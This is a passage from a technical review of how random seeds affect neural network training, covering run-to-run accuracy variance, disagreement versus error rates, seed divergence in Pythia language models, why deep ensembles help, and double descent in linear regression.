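These figures also show how much two typical networks differ. A standard deviation of 0.145 points on 10,000 images means that ε_i(1 − ε_i) averages about 0.021. The chance that exactly one of two networks gets image i wrong is 2ε_i(1 − ε_i), so this happens on about 420 images. Each network makes about 558 mistakes, and shares roughly 350 of them with the other network. The two totals typically differ by only about 20, so changing the seed affects which images a network gets wrong far more than how many it gets wrong.

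Most of that difference of 20 comes from which images happen to be in the test set. A network's true accuracy is its accuracy over the full distribution of test images. With enough images, independent mistakes average out, so only the variance beyond the formula's value reflects real differences between networks. Jordan proved that this excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy. For the 64-epoch networks, this gives a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points. On an unlimited test set, two of these networks would typically differ by about 5 mistakes per 10,000 images.

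The result doesn't depend on long training. In a later paper on fast training methods, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) trained a different network 10,000 times for about ten epochs each. Across runs, the standard deviation was 0.157 percentage points for test-set accuracy and an estimated 0.037 points for true accuracy. He concludes that the variation depends on how close a run comes to convergence rather than how many epochs it lasts. Both studies come from one researcher and rely mainly on one dataset, although he found a similarly small figure, 0.034 points, for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet.

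### When the seed does change accuracy

The first of Jordan's two exceptions is unstable training. He took two versions of BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and trained each further to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, repeating this 1,000 separate times with different seeds. The standard deviation of true accuracy across seeds was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger one. For the larger version, trying several seeds and keeping the best therefore produces a better model.

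Training can start to become unstable with little change in the spread of test scores. When Jordan doubled the learning rate (the size of the training steps) in his CIFAR-10 pipeline from 0.5 to 1.0, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy rose fivefold.

The second exception is distribution shift, and it bears more directly on deployment. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on other collections of images with the same kinds of label:

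| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 (a new sample meant to match ImageNet) | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 points |

Networks that are nearly equal on ordinary photographs therefore differ measurably on drawings. According to Jordan, a typical batch of 50 runs includes two networks whose accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch differs by more than one point. This is evidence that the seed affects performance under shift, but the effect is modest, since two networks picked at random typically differ by about 0.3 points.

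A seed that does well under one distribution shift generally has no advantage under others. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch correlated weakly with accuracy on ImageNet-R (R² = 0.14), which Jordan attributes to the sketch-like images in both sets. R² was below 0.01 for every other pair of test sets.

Jordan doesn't claim to know why shift increases the variance, but he says the result supports a theory that Cohen-Wang and colleagues had worked out for a simple linear classifier. In that theory, predictions depend more on the initial weights when test inputs have features that never occur in training, because training never adjusts the weights for those features. An input on which the two sensors disagree is an example of such an input.

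### Why disagreement is about as large as error

Marx and colleagues proved that two networks with error rate e can disagree on at most 2e of their inputs. In 2020 Nakkiran and Bansal noticed that networks trained on separate datasets actually disagree on close to e. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that networks trained on identical data disagree only slightly less than that.

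Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The networks in each pair differed only in their initial weights or the order of their training data. The error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so two networks with 10% error would disagree on about 8 to 10% of inputs. The pattern also held roughly for networks trained on 2,000 images, even though they got more than half of their answers wrong. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so Jiang and colleagues propose using it to estimate a network's error on new, unlabelled data.

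They explain the near-equality by calibration. Suppose we train a very large number of networks and write q_c(x) for the share that give input x the label c. The pipeline is class-wise calibrated if, among all inputs with q_c(x) = q, a share q belong to class c. For example, among all images that 30% of the networks label as cats, 30% must be cats.

The proof, which Jordan simplifies, takes two steps. A randomly chosen network labels x as c with probability q_c(x), and a second one gives some other label with probability 1 − q_c(x). The average disagreement rate is therefore

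E[ Σ_c q_c(x)(1 − q_c(x)) ].

The error rate can be calculated in the same way as the disagreement rate, with the true class in place of the first network's prediction. When the true class is c, a network is wrong with probability 1 − q_c(x). If the ensemble is calibrated, then among inputs with the same vote shares, the true class is c for a fraction q_c of them on average. The error rate is therefore the same sum, Σ_c q_c(1 − q_c), so a network disagrees with the truth as often as it disagrees with another network.

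Take 100 images that 70% of the networks call cats and 30% call dogs. Two networks disagree on a given image with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. Whether this matches the error rate depends on what the images really show:

| What the 100 images show | Disagreement rate | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 cats and 30 dogs (calibrated) | 42% | 42% |
| 100 cats | 42% | 30% |
| 100 dogs | 42% | 70% |

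The disagreement and error rates match only in the first row. If every image showed a dog and every network classified it as a cat, disagreement would be 0% and error 100%.

Calibration also accounts for the random variation in test scores. With two classes, disagreement on an input is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of networks that choose the first class. The variance of a network's mistake on that input is q(1 − q), which is half as much. Calibration makes average disagreement equal to the error rate, so when true accuracy barely varies between runs, the variance of the error rate on n test inputs is about

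Var ≈ (error rate) / (2n).

For example, an error rate of 5% on 10,000 inputs gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and its values closely matched the observed ones (R² = 0.996). Some variation in test scores is therefore unavoidable in a well-calibrated pipeline, and it doesn't indicate that some seeds are better than others.

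Nobody in this line of work has proved that trained networks must be calibrated. Jiang and colleagues observed that their ensembles approximately were, but say they don't prove why. Common techniques can make calibration worse. When Jordan (2024) averaged each network's outputs over shifted and mirrored copies of every test image, the standard deviation of test accuracy fell from 0.157 to 0.128 points, but the calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.053.

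Distribution shift can break the equality between disagreement and error too. Jiang and colleagues tested it on PACS, a dataset that shows the same seven classes as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement still roughly matched error under most shifts between these styles. The two did not match for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

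Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theory may be impractical for this reason. They show that an ensemble's calibration can worsen as disagreement grows, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, and with labels one can measure the error directly. The evidence therefore supports a near-equality between disagreement and error rates for standard image classifiers on familiar data, but under distribution shift a low disagreement rate does not guarantee a low error rate.

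### A change to one bit

Very small changes at the start of training are enough to produce this disagreement. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one source of randomness at a time. For each source, they trained a 14-layer residual network 100 times on CIFAR-10 and compared all pairs of the resulting networks.

| What varied between runs | Disagreement rate | Standard deviation of accuracy |
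|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% | 0.23 points |
| Order of the data | 10.6% | 0.25 points |
| Random alterations of the images | 10.7% | 0.23 points |
| Low-level arithmetic on the graphics processor | 10.5% | 0.22 points |
| All of these | 10.7% | 0.26 points |

The networks were about 90% accurate, so disagreement was again close to the error rate. Varying any single source produced almost as much variation as varying all of them together, so their effects don't simply add up. This was true even of the tiny rounding differences that arise because a graphics processor doesn't always carry out its calculations in exactly the same way.

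Summers and Dinneen then made every run identical except for one weight in the first layer, which they changed by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, test accuracy differed by 0.18 points after the first epoch, 2.33 points after the second and 10.42 points after the third. By the end of training the gap had almost closed, with accuracies of 90.0% and 90.12%. When they repeated the experiment with different weights, this tiny change produced roughly as much variation in performance as any other source of randomness.

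Jordan replicated the finding by multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, networks that differed only in that weight disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. After short training the gap was larger, with disagreement of 7.0 to 7.5% for the single-weight change and about 8.5% for different seeds. This dependence on training length may explain some conflicting results in earlier work. Fort and colleagues, for example, found that the initial weights mattered more than the order of the data, and that the effect of the order grew with the learning rate.

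Almost identical initial weights lead to predictors that differ as much as those from unrelated ones, so the weights a run starts from don't determine its predictor in any useful sense. Fixing the seed can make a run repeatable, but the predictor is just as arbitrary, because changing one bit of the initial weights would have produced a different one.

Summers and Dinneen found this amplification only in networks with more than one layer. A single-layer network follows nearly the same training path after a one-bit change. Its loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys, so a suitable training schedule always leads to the lowest value.

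The pipeline, not the seed, sets the overall size of the initial weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of many sizes. With plain gradient descent on small batches of images and a low learning rate, every size led to over 99.5% training accuracy, but average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. With a standard well-tuned recipe, the differences disappeared and test accuracy was 94.2%. A good pipeline can therefore make accuracy insensitive to the size of the initial weights. In Jordan's networks, which came from a similarly well-tuned pipeline, individual predictions still depended on the seed even though accuracy hardly did.

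### Language models

Disagreement rates measure only how often the label changes, so they miss differences in confidence. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, trained 100 copies of a small network to separate two CIFAR-10 classes and compared individual networks with the average of the others. Two of the networks had similar accuracy and disagreement rates, but one was unsure about many more images. This difference may not matter for a classifier that only has to name a class. It matters more for a language model, which gives a probability to every next token (a word or part of a word) and usually generates text by sampling from those probabilities.

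Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore compared the full probabilities. If two models give token s the probabilities p(s) and p′(s) after the same text, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_s p(s) log( p(s) / p′(s) ).

The KL divergence between two models' predictions is zero only when their probabilities are identical. Suppose one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, while another gives them 90% and 10%. The first token is more likely under both models, so their disagreement rate is zero, but the KL divergence is about 0.31 (with natural logarithms).

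Fehlauer and colleagues used five seeds for each of five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They averaged the divergence between seeds over 4,662 positions in held-out text, at checkpoints throughout training, and found four phases:

1. **Up to about step 16**, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token, so they are similar because none has learned anything yet.
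2. **From step 16 to 256**, they quickly become more alike. They are learning how common each token is, and these frequencies are the same for every seed.
3. **From step 256 to about 2,000**, they quickly become less alike. They are starting to use the preceding text, and models from different seeds use it differently.
4. **After about step 2,000**, they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

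The models' average prediction error falls throughout all four phases, so in the third phase models from different seeds all get closer to the true distribution of text while moving further from one another. This is possible because each can improve on different passages first. The fourth phase begins at about the time the models become able to use patterns from much earlier in a text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that this ability may stabilise training, but the evidence is only that the two changes coincide.

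The smallest models trained from different seeds finish training about as far apart as they started. Larger ones move steadily towards a common solution, though they don't reach it within the training run. Models from different seeds come to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare tokens they end up further apart than they were before training. Ordinary text is mostly common words, so an average over it can hide large differences on names and technical terms.

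Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that they used only a small sample of English text, and that the gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training may have affected the early phases. They found a broadly similar pattern when they tested the Pythia models on choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The last two phases also appeared in a set of BERT models, for which no early checkpoints were available.

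For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues added 45 training runs to the original Pythia models, giving ten seeds for each of five model sizes. They compared the models' scores on language tasks, their internal representations and how their weights changed during training. They concluded that language modelling is "largely stable" across seeds, "with some exceptions".

The two conclusions are compatible, even though they concern the same models, because task scores can be stable while the probabilities of individual tokens vary. Jordan's image classifiers similarly had nearly equal accuracy but made different mistakes. Fehlauer and colleagues also note that some earlier comparisons between seeds used correlations, which can miss differences in confidence. For example, if two models base their predictions only on how common each token is, and one is more confident than the other,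 their scores for individual tokens can be almost perfectly correlated even though their probabilities differ.

The largest models in both studies have 410 million weights, far fewer than the largest commercial language models. The bigger Pythia models reconverged faster, which suggests that predictors from different seeds might be more alike at commercial scale. But this is an extrapolation from five small model sizes, and neither study tested it by training a large commercial model repeatedly.

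## Why does averaging networks from different seeds help, and what does the gain prove?

Networks from different seeds make partly different mistakes, and averaging their predictions cancels some of them. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports that averaging five ResNet-20 networks raised test accuracy from 93.0% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.4% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100. Such a gain doesn't prove that the networks learned different things about the data, because it follows from simple algebra whenever their predictions differ, whatever made them differ.

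### The ambiguity decomposition

For squared error, the gain has an exact formula, which researchers usually credit to Krogh and Vedelsby. Let f₁, …, f_M be the members' predictions for one input, f̄ their average and y the right answer. Each member's error splits into three terms:

(f_m − y)² = (f_m − f̄)² + 2(f_m − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)².

Now average over the members. The middle term vanishes, because the deviations f_m − f̄ add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

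(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (f_m − y)² − (1/M) Σ (f_m − f̄)².

The ensemble's error equals the members' average error minus their average squared distance from the mean, known as the ambiguity.

Suppose the target is 1.0 and three networks predict 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5. Their squared errors are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.1167. The mean prediction is 1.1, and the squared distances from it are 0.16, 0 and 0.16, which average 0.1067. The ensemble's error is 0.1167 − 0.1067 = 0.01. The second network has the same error on its own, so the formula guarantees an improvement on the average member but not on the best one.

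The ambiguity doesn't depend on the right answer. If all three networks predicted 1 more than before, averaging would still reduce the error by 0.1067, but the ensemble's error would be 1.21 because averaging can't remove an error that all the members share.

Averaging helps regardless of why the predictions differ. If we copied one trained network ten times and added independent random noise to each copy's outputs, the average would beat the typical copy, although all ten had learned the same thing. A gain on held-out data therefore proves that the predictions differ there, not that the networks learned different concepts. The lack of a gain doesn't prove that the predictors are the same. The two sensor predictors with weights (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) agree on every held-out input, so averaging them gains nothing there, but they give different outputs when one sensor fails.

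Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, give a similar decomposition for any convex loss, which includes the cross-entropy. For classifiers, the closest match to the squared-error formula uses the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Averaging lowers it by exactly the variance of the members' probabilities, as Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) note in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*

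Averaging is not guaranteed to improve accuracy. Suppose three networks classify an image into one of two classes, and they give the correct class probabilities of 51%, 51% and 10%. Two of the three are right, but the average is 37%, so the ensemble is wrong. The Brier score still improves, from an average of 0.86 for the members to 0.79 for the ensemble. Experiments show that ensembles of image classifiers usually do gain accuracy, but the algebra does not guarantee it.

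The decomposition also implies that a setting that makes each member slightly worse is worth choosing if it increases the spread by more. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared tuning networks one at a time with tuning the whole ensemble, on image, graph, tabular and text classification. Tuning the whole ensemble generally did as well or better, with the clearest gains in deciding when to stop training and how far to rescale the networks' confidence.

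### Does each seed learn different features?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, propose a stronger explanation. They call data "multi-view" when several features can each identify a class. For example, either headlights or wheels might identify a car. Suppose most photographs of cars show both, but a small share μ of all images show only one of their class's two features. Training then goes roughly as follows:

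1. The random initial weights happen to favour one feature, and training strengthens it.
2. That feature is enough for nearly all the training images, so the loss falls and there is little pressure to learn the other one.
3. The network memorises the few training images that lack its feature, and reaches 100% training accuracy without learning what they have in common.
4. On a new image that shows only the other feature, the network fails.

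About half of the one-feature images will show the feature that a given network missed, so its error should be about μ/2. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a two-layer convolutional network trained on data with this structure has an error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, while the average of enough independently trained networks has an error of at most 0.01μ. A rough calculation shows why a few networks are enough. If each network learns one of the two features at random with equal probability, and the average classifies an image correctly when at least one network has learned its feature, then seven networks all miss a given feature with probability (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%.

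They also proved that distillation can transfer the ensemble's improvement to a single network. In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to match the probabilities of a trained model (the teacher) instead of the original labels. A student of the whole ensemble also reaches an error of at most 0.01μ. If the teacher is a single network of the same size as the student, the bound is 0.26μ. This is close to the 0.25μ we would expect if the student combined the teacher's randomly chosen feature with one of its own.

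Allen-Zhu and Li then tested whether the ensemble helps simply because it is a larger model. If so, training the sum of the ten networks as one large model should work at least as well as training them separately. They made the same comparison for a linear approximation of a network, whose features stay fixed at their random initial values. The figures are test accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Model | Single | Ten trained separately, then averaged | Ten trained together | One distilled from the ensemble |
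|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network (ResNet-28-2) | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% |
| Linear approximation with fixed features | 31.9% (best of ten) | 38.3% | 41.5% | 31.4% |

For the residual network, joint training did worse than a single network, and with much wider networks it gained at most half a point. For the fixed features, however, joint training beat the ensemble and distillation failed. Independent training therefore helps ordinary networks in a way that enlarging the model doesn't, and one network of the original size can capture most of the benefit.

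These contrasts are better evidence for the multi-view account than the ensemble's gain is, because averaging also improved the linear approximations by more than six points, and they can't learn new features.

In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on artificial inputs drawn from Gaussian distributions, with labels generated by another network. Averaging didn't improve accuracy, even though accuracy varied more between seeds than it did on CIFAR-100. They conclude that different seeds are not enough and the data must also have a suitable structure. This holds for accuracy, but averaging must still have improved on the networks' mean Brier score if their probabilities differed at all. The theorems apply only to constructed data, so they prove that the multi-view mechanism can produce a gain, but not how much of the gain on real photographs it accounts for.

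### The Bayesian reading

Wilson and Izmailov explain the gain without assuming that each network learns a different feature. In Bayesian statistics, we start with a prior, a probability distribution over weights before seeing any data. The training data D turn it into a posterior p(w | D), which gives more probability to weights that fit. The prediction for an input x is an average over all of them:

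p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Wilson and Izmailov interpret a deep ensemble as approximating it with a few good solutions from different regions of weight space. Many samples from around a single solution would add little, because they compute nearly the same function.

In the sensor problem, the correspondence is exact. Suppose the prior gives w1 and w2 independent standard normal distributions. The data fix the sum of the weights at 2 but carry no information about their difference c, so the posterior consists of the weights (1 + c/2, 1 − c/2), where c keeps its prior distribution. Gradient descent leaves c unchanged, so if the initial weights are drawn from the same prior, each run returns an exact sample from the posterior. On the input (1, 0), the predictions from many seeds average 1, with a standard deviation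 of about 0.71.

In deep networks, gradient descent is not guaranteed to sample from the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov tested how well a deep ensemble approximates the true Bayesian prediction on a small regression problem, where long sampling runs gave a close estimate of that prediction. The ensemble came closer to it than a standard Bayesian approximation built around one solution. This result directly supports their reading on a small problem, but the same check is much harder for a large network.

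*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles perform Bayesian averaging exactly. It relies on empirical Bayes, which uses the data to choose the prior instead of fixing it beforehand. If the prior puts all its probability on the solutions that training found, then averaging their predictions gives the exact Bayesian prediction. The description is then accurate, but it explains less about why ensembles work, because such a prior can be found only after training.

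Whichever version one accepts, the Bayesian reading needs only different functions that fit the data well. It doesn't imply that the average is right where the data don't determine the answer, as when the second sensor has failed.

### Could one larger network do the same?

If a single larger network can match an ensemble, the ensemble's gain doesn't show that combining different predictors has a benefit one network can't provide. Abe and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In one comparison, an average of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had nearly equal Brier scores. Compared with one ResNet-18, both also tended to improve most on the same images.

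Earlier work had found that a single network's accuracy on ordinary images largely predicts its accuracy under distribution shift. Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better under shift than this relationship predicts, using newly collected test sets, images from another source and artificially corrupted images. They found that ensembles follow the same relationship as single networks. An ensemble does better than its members under shift, but only about as well as a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images. This counts against the explanation Fort and colleagues had suggested, that ensembles are robust because their members are diverse.

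Dern and colleagues studied random-feature models, in which training fits only the output layer and the hidden weights keep their random initial values. They proved that when each model has more features than training examples and there is no penalty on the weights, an average of infinitely many models gives the same prediction on every input as one infinitely wide model. With a small penalty, the predictions are approximately the same. In these models, the gain from ensembling only makes up for each member's limited width, although averaging smaller models can also remove the peak of double descent.

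In a finite example, Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the last layer of random residual networks on CIFAR-10. The best of ten networks reached 42.2% accuracy, their ensemble average reached 48.6%, and one model that used all their features reached 53.2%. But joint training works well for this kind of model, so neither the theorem nor the example settles the question for networks that learn their features.

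However, Zhang and Bottou (2023) found that the combined internal features of several small networks trained from different seeds did much better than those of one large network. They used linear probing, which freezes the features and trains a new linear classifier on them, here for data from a different distribution. Yunis reports the same effect in his own experiments, even though the large network had more weights.

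The two sets of results are compatible. Linear probing trains a new classifier on labelled examples from the new distribution, so that classifier can use features that the original networks learned but hardly used. Abe and colleagues tested the networks' original predictions, without retraining. Networks trained from different seeds can therefore learn features that are useful under distribution shift without the averaged prediction making any special use of them.

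### Language models trained on limited data

The comparison with a larger network also depends on the amount of data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues limited the training text to 200 million tokens but assumed unlimited computing power. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights. Their loss was the average negative log probability that a model gave to the correct next token in held-out text.

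With the usual settings, larger models eventually overfitted. The best weight decay turned out to be up to about 30 times the usual value, and once Kim and colleagues had tuned it, the loss fell steadily with model size. They then fitted curves to estimate where each approach would end up:

| Approach | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Single models with the usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| Ever larger single models, with tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
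| Ever more 300-million-weight models, with settings tuned for one model | 3.34 |
| Ever more 300-million-weight models, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 |

The limits are extrapolated from four model sizes and ensembles of at most five to eight members. But the conclusion that ensembles can beat the estimated limit for single models, 3.43, doesn't depend on the ensemble extrapolation, because an average of just three 300-million-weight models already had a lower loss than that. The members do have to be large enough, since the estimated limit for ensembles of 150-million-weight models was higher than 3.43.

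Ensembles usually did best when their members trained for twice as many passes through the data as the best single model, with half the weight decay, which lets each member overfit more. One 300-million-weight model trained this way had a loss of 3.71, worse than the 3.57 of the best single model of that size, but an ensemble of eight such models reached 3.32. Fredsgaard and Schmidt describe this trade-off, in which members that perform worse individually form a better ensemble.

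Kim and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. The gain then has an exact formula, which again doesn't depend on the right answer. For each token s, let G(s) be the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, and let Z be the sum of G(s) over all tokens. Z is 1 if the members agree exactly and smaller otherwise. Dividing each G(s) by Z turns them into probabilities, so

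ensemble loss = average member loss − log(1/Z).

Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two possible tokens, and another assigns 90% and 10%. The geometric means are 0.735 and 0.2, which sum to Z = 0.935, and the ensemble's loss is 0.067 below the members' average whichever token comes next. Likewise, the fall from about 3.71 to 3.32 measures how far apart the eight models' predictions were on held-out text, but it doesn't show whether the models learned different concepts.

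Kim and colleagues favour the multi-view account, and two of their experiments fit it. Training ten models jointly as one improved the loss by only 0.02 over a single model. They also distilled the ensemble of eight into one 300-million-weight model by training it on a mixture of real text and text from the ensemble's members. The distilled model reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement and beating the estimated limit for ever larger single models. A small network can therefore compute nearly as good a predictor as the ensemble, but ordinary training on 200 million tokens doesn't produce it.

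Their seeds set both the initial weights and the order of the data. Varying either one alone gave most of the benefit of varying both, and varying the order helped somewhat more. Fort and colleagues had found initial weights more important for image classifiers, so the ranking evidently depends on the pipeline. In either case, the losses of individual models had a standard deviation of only 0.007 to 0.008. Choosing a lucky seed would therefore gain far less than the 0.25 difference in loss between the best single model of this size and the ensemble of eight.

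The advantage of ensembles persisted when Kim and colleagues raised the amount of text to 1.6 billion tokens. That is still tiny by commercial standards, and the result doesn't show that ensembles beat larger models when fresh data is plentiful. But it limits how far we can generalise from Abe and colleagues' results, because a larger single network may be unable to catch up with an ensemble when both must reuse a small dataset.

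### What is lost when the members share weights?

The members of a deep ensemble usually end up in different basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss along the straight line between them. Lion and colleagues investigated how much of the gain depends on this. They trained one ResNet-20 for part of the usual time, made five copies and finished training each with a different data order. Training was already stable, in the sense of Frankle and colleagues, when they made the copies, so all five ended in the same basin.

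They also tried to bring knowledge from other basins into this one. Each copy finished its training by partly imitating a different member of an ordinary deep ensemble, while staying in the shared basin. On CIFAR-100, the results were:

| Ensemble of five | Average member accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate seeds | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 points |
| One basin | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 points |
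| One basin, imitating networks from other basins | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 points |

Confining the networks to one basin halved the gain from averaging but didn't eliminate it, so predictors can differ in useful ways without being in different basins. On the easier CIFAR-10, the one-basin ensemble reached 94.2%, almost as good as the 94.4% for separate seeds.

Lion and colleagues take the success of the imitating networks as evidence that one basin contains enough diversity for a strong ensemble. The table supports only the weaker conclusion that one basin can hold a strong ensemble. It doesn't show that the members differ as much as networks from separate seeds do, because imitation made the individual networks almost two points better without increasing the gain from averaging them. For Vision Transformers, the gap between the two groups was larger. The imitating networks reached 58.7%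 on CIFAR-100 and 42.3% on a harder dataset, compared with 59.9% and 44.1% for the separate seeds.

In principle, reordering the units could move a whole deep ensemble into one basin without changing any member's predictions. Lion and colleagues tried this with the weight-matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues, but couldn't connect all five networks at once. After matching, random blends of the networks' weights had accuracy on CIFAR-100 41 to 45 points below the members' average.

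BatchEnsemble reduces the compute and memory an ensemble needs by making its members share most of their weights. Every member uses the same weight matrix W, and member i multiplies the entry in row a and column b by two numbers of its own, r_i(a) and s_i(b). A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. Some differences in these numbers can't make the members' predictions differ, because they only rescale ReLU units, which leaves the function unchanged.

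*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It measures disagreement between members with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when all members give identical probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on heavily corrupted images | Spread on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | – |
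| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.037 |

BatchEnsemble's members had almost no spread, and averaging them did no better than a single network. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, the members also had nearly identical weights and almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images. The nominal number of members is therefore no evidence that an ensemble contains several different predictors. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results, but it used larger networks and at least three times as much training. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the extra capacity.

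## What does double descent show about which solution training picks?

In double descent, test error first falls as models grow, because a larger model can capture more of the structure in the data. It then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and falls again. Statistics textbooks described only the U-shaped curve formed by the first fall and the rise. On their account, a model large enough to memorise its training data should do badly on new examples.

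D'Amour and colleagues connect double descent to underspecification on the grounds that a model with more weights than training examples usually has many exact fits. This is true of models beyond the peak, but it can't explain the peak itself, which in the simplest case occurs where there is only one exact fit.

Belkin and colleagues named the pattern in 2018 and found it in small neural networks, decision trees, boosting and linear regression. For the regression, they used 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and up to 60,000 random functions of each image as features. When Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) repeated the experiment in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, the test error rose by orders of magnitude as the number of features approached 10,000, then fell steeply. Adlam and Pennington (2020) point out in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*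 that Geman and colleagues had already seen the variance of small neural networks fall with width in the early 1990s, and had put it down to a quirk of the optimisation.

In 2019 Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in modern convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers. The peak in test error was larger when they replaced some of the training labels with random ones. They defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly, and found that test error peaks when this number is close to the number of training examples. Longer training raises effective model complexity, as increasing the network's size does, so a large network can cross this threshold during a single run. Its test error then falls, rises and falls again. Adding training data can also increase test error by bringing a network that was past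 the threshold back to it.

### The peak in linear regression

We can calculate the whole curve for linear regression. Suppose we have n training examples, each with a vector x of p features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each label is y = x·β + ε, where the true weights β have a squared length of 1 (the signal) and the noise ε has a variance of 0.2. If training returns the weights b, the excess error, meaning the expected squared error on a new example minus the noise variance, is ‖b − β‖².

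With fewer features than examples, least squares has one best solution, which misses β only because of the noise in the labels. For large n and p, the excess error is

0.2 · p/(n − p).

With more features than examples, there are infinitely many exact fits. Gradient descent from zero returns the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Its excess error is

(1 − n/p) + 0.2 · n/(p − n).

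The first term is lost signal. The n examples carry information about β in only n of the p directions in weight space, and the minimum-norm solution is zero in all the others. No direction is special in this model, so the n directions hold a share n/p of the signal on average and the rest is lost. The second term is the effect of label noise. Hastie and colleagues derived these limits in 2019, and they give the following values:

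| p/n | Lost signal | Effect of noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.00 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

Noise alone produces the peak. Its effect grows without limit as p approaches n from either side. Once p exceeds n, this effect shrinks but the lost signal grows, so the excess error falls to a minimum of about 0.69 at p/n ≈ 1.8 and then rises towards 1, the excess error of a model that always predicts zero.

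Unlike the usual curve, this model's curve has no first descent, because the p features contain the whole signal however few there are. Its second descent also never gets below the error at p/n = 0.5, so the model explains the peak but not why very large networks are often the best.

If we fix the number of features at 100, the table's rows for p/n = 2 and 1.1 correspond to 50 and about 91 examples. Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 91 therefore triples the excess error.

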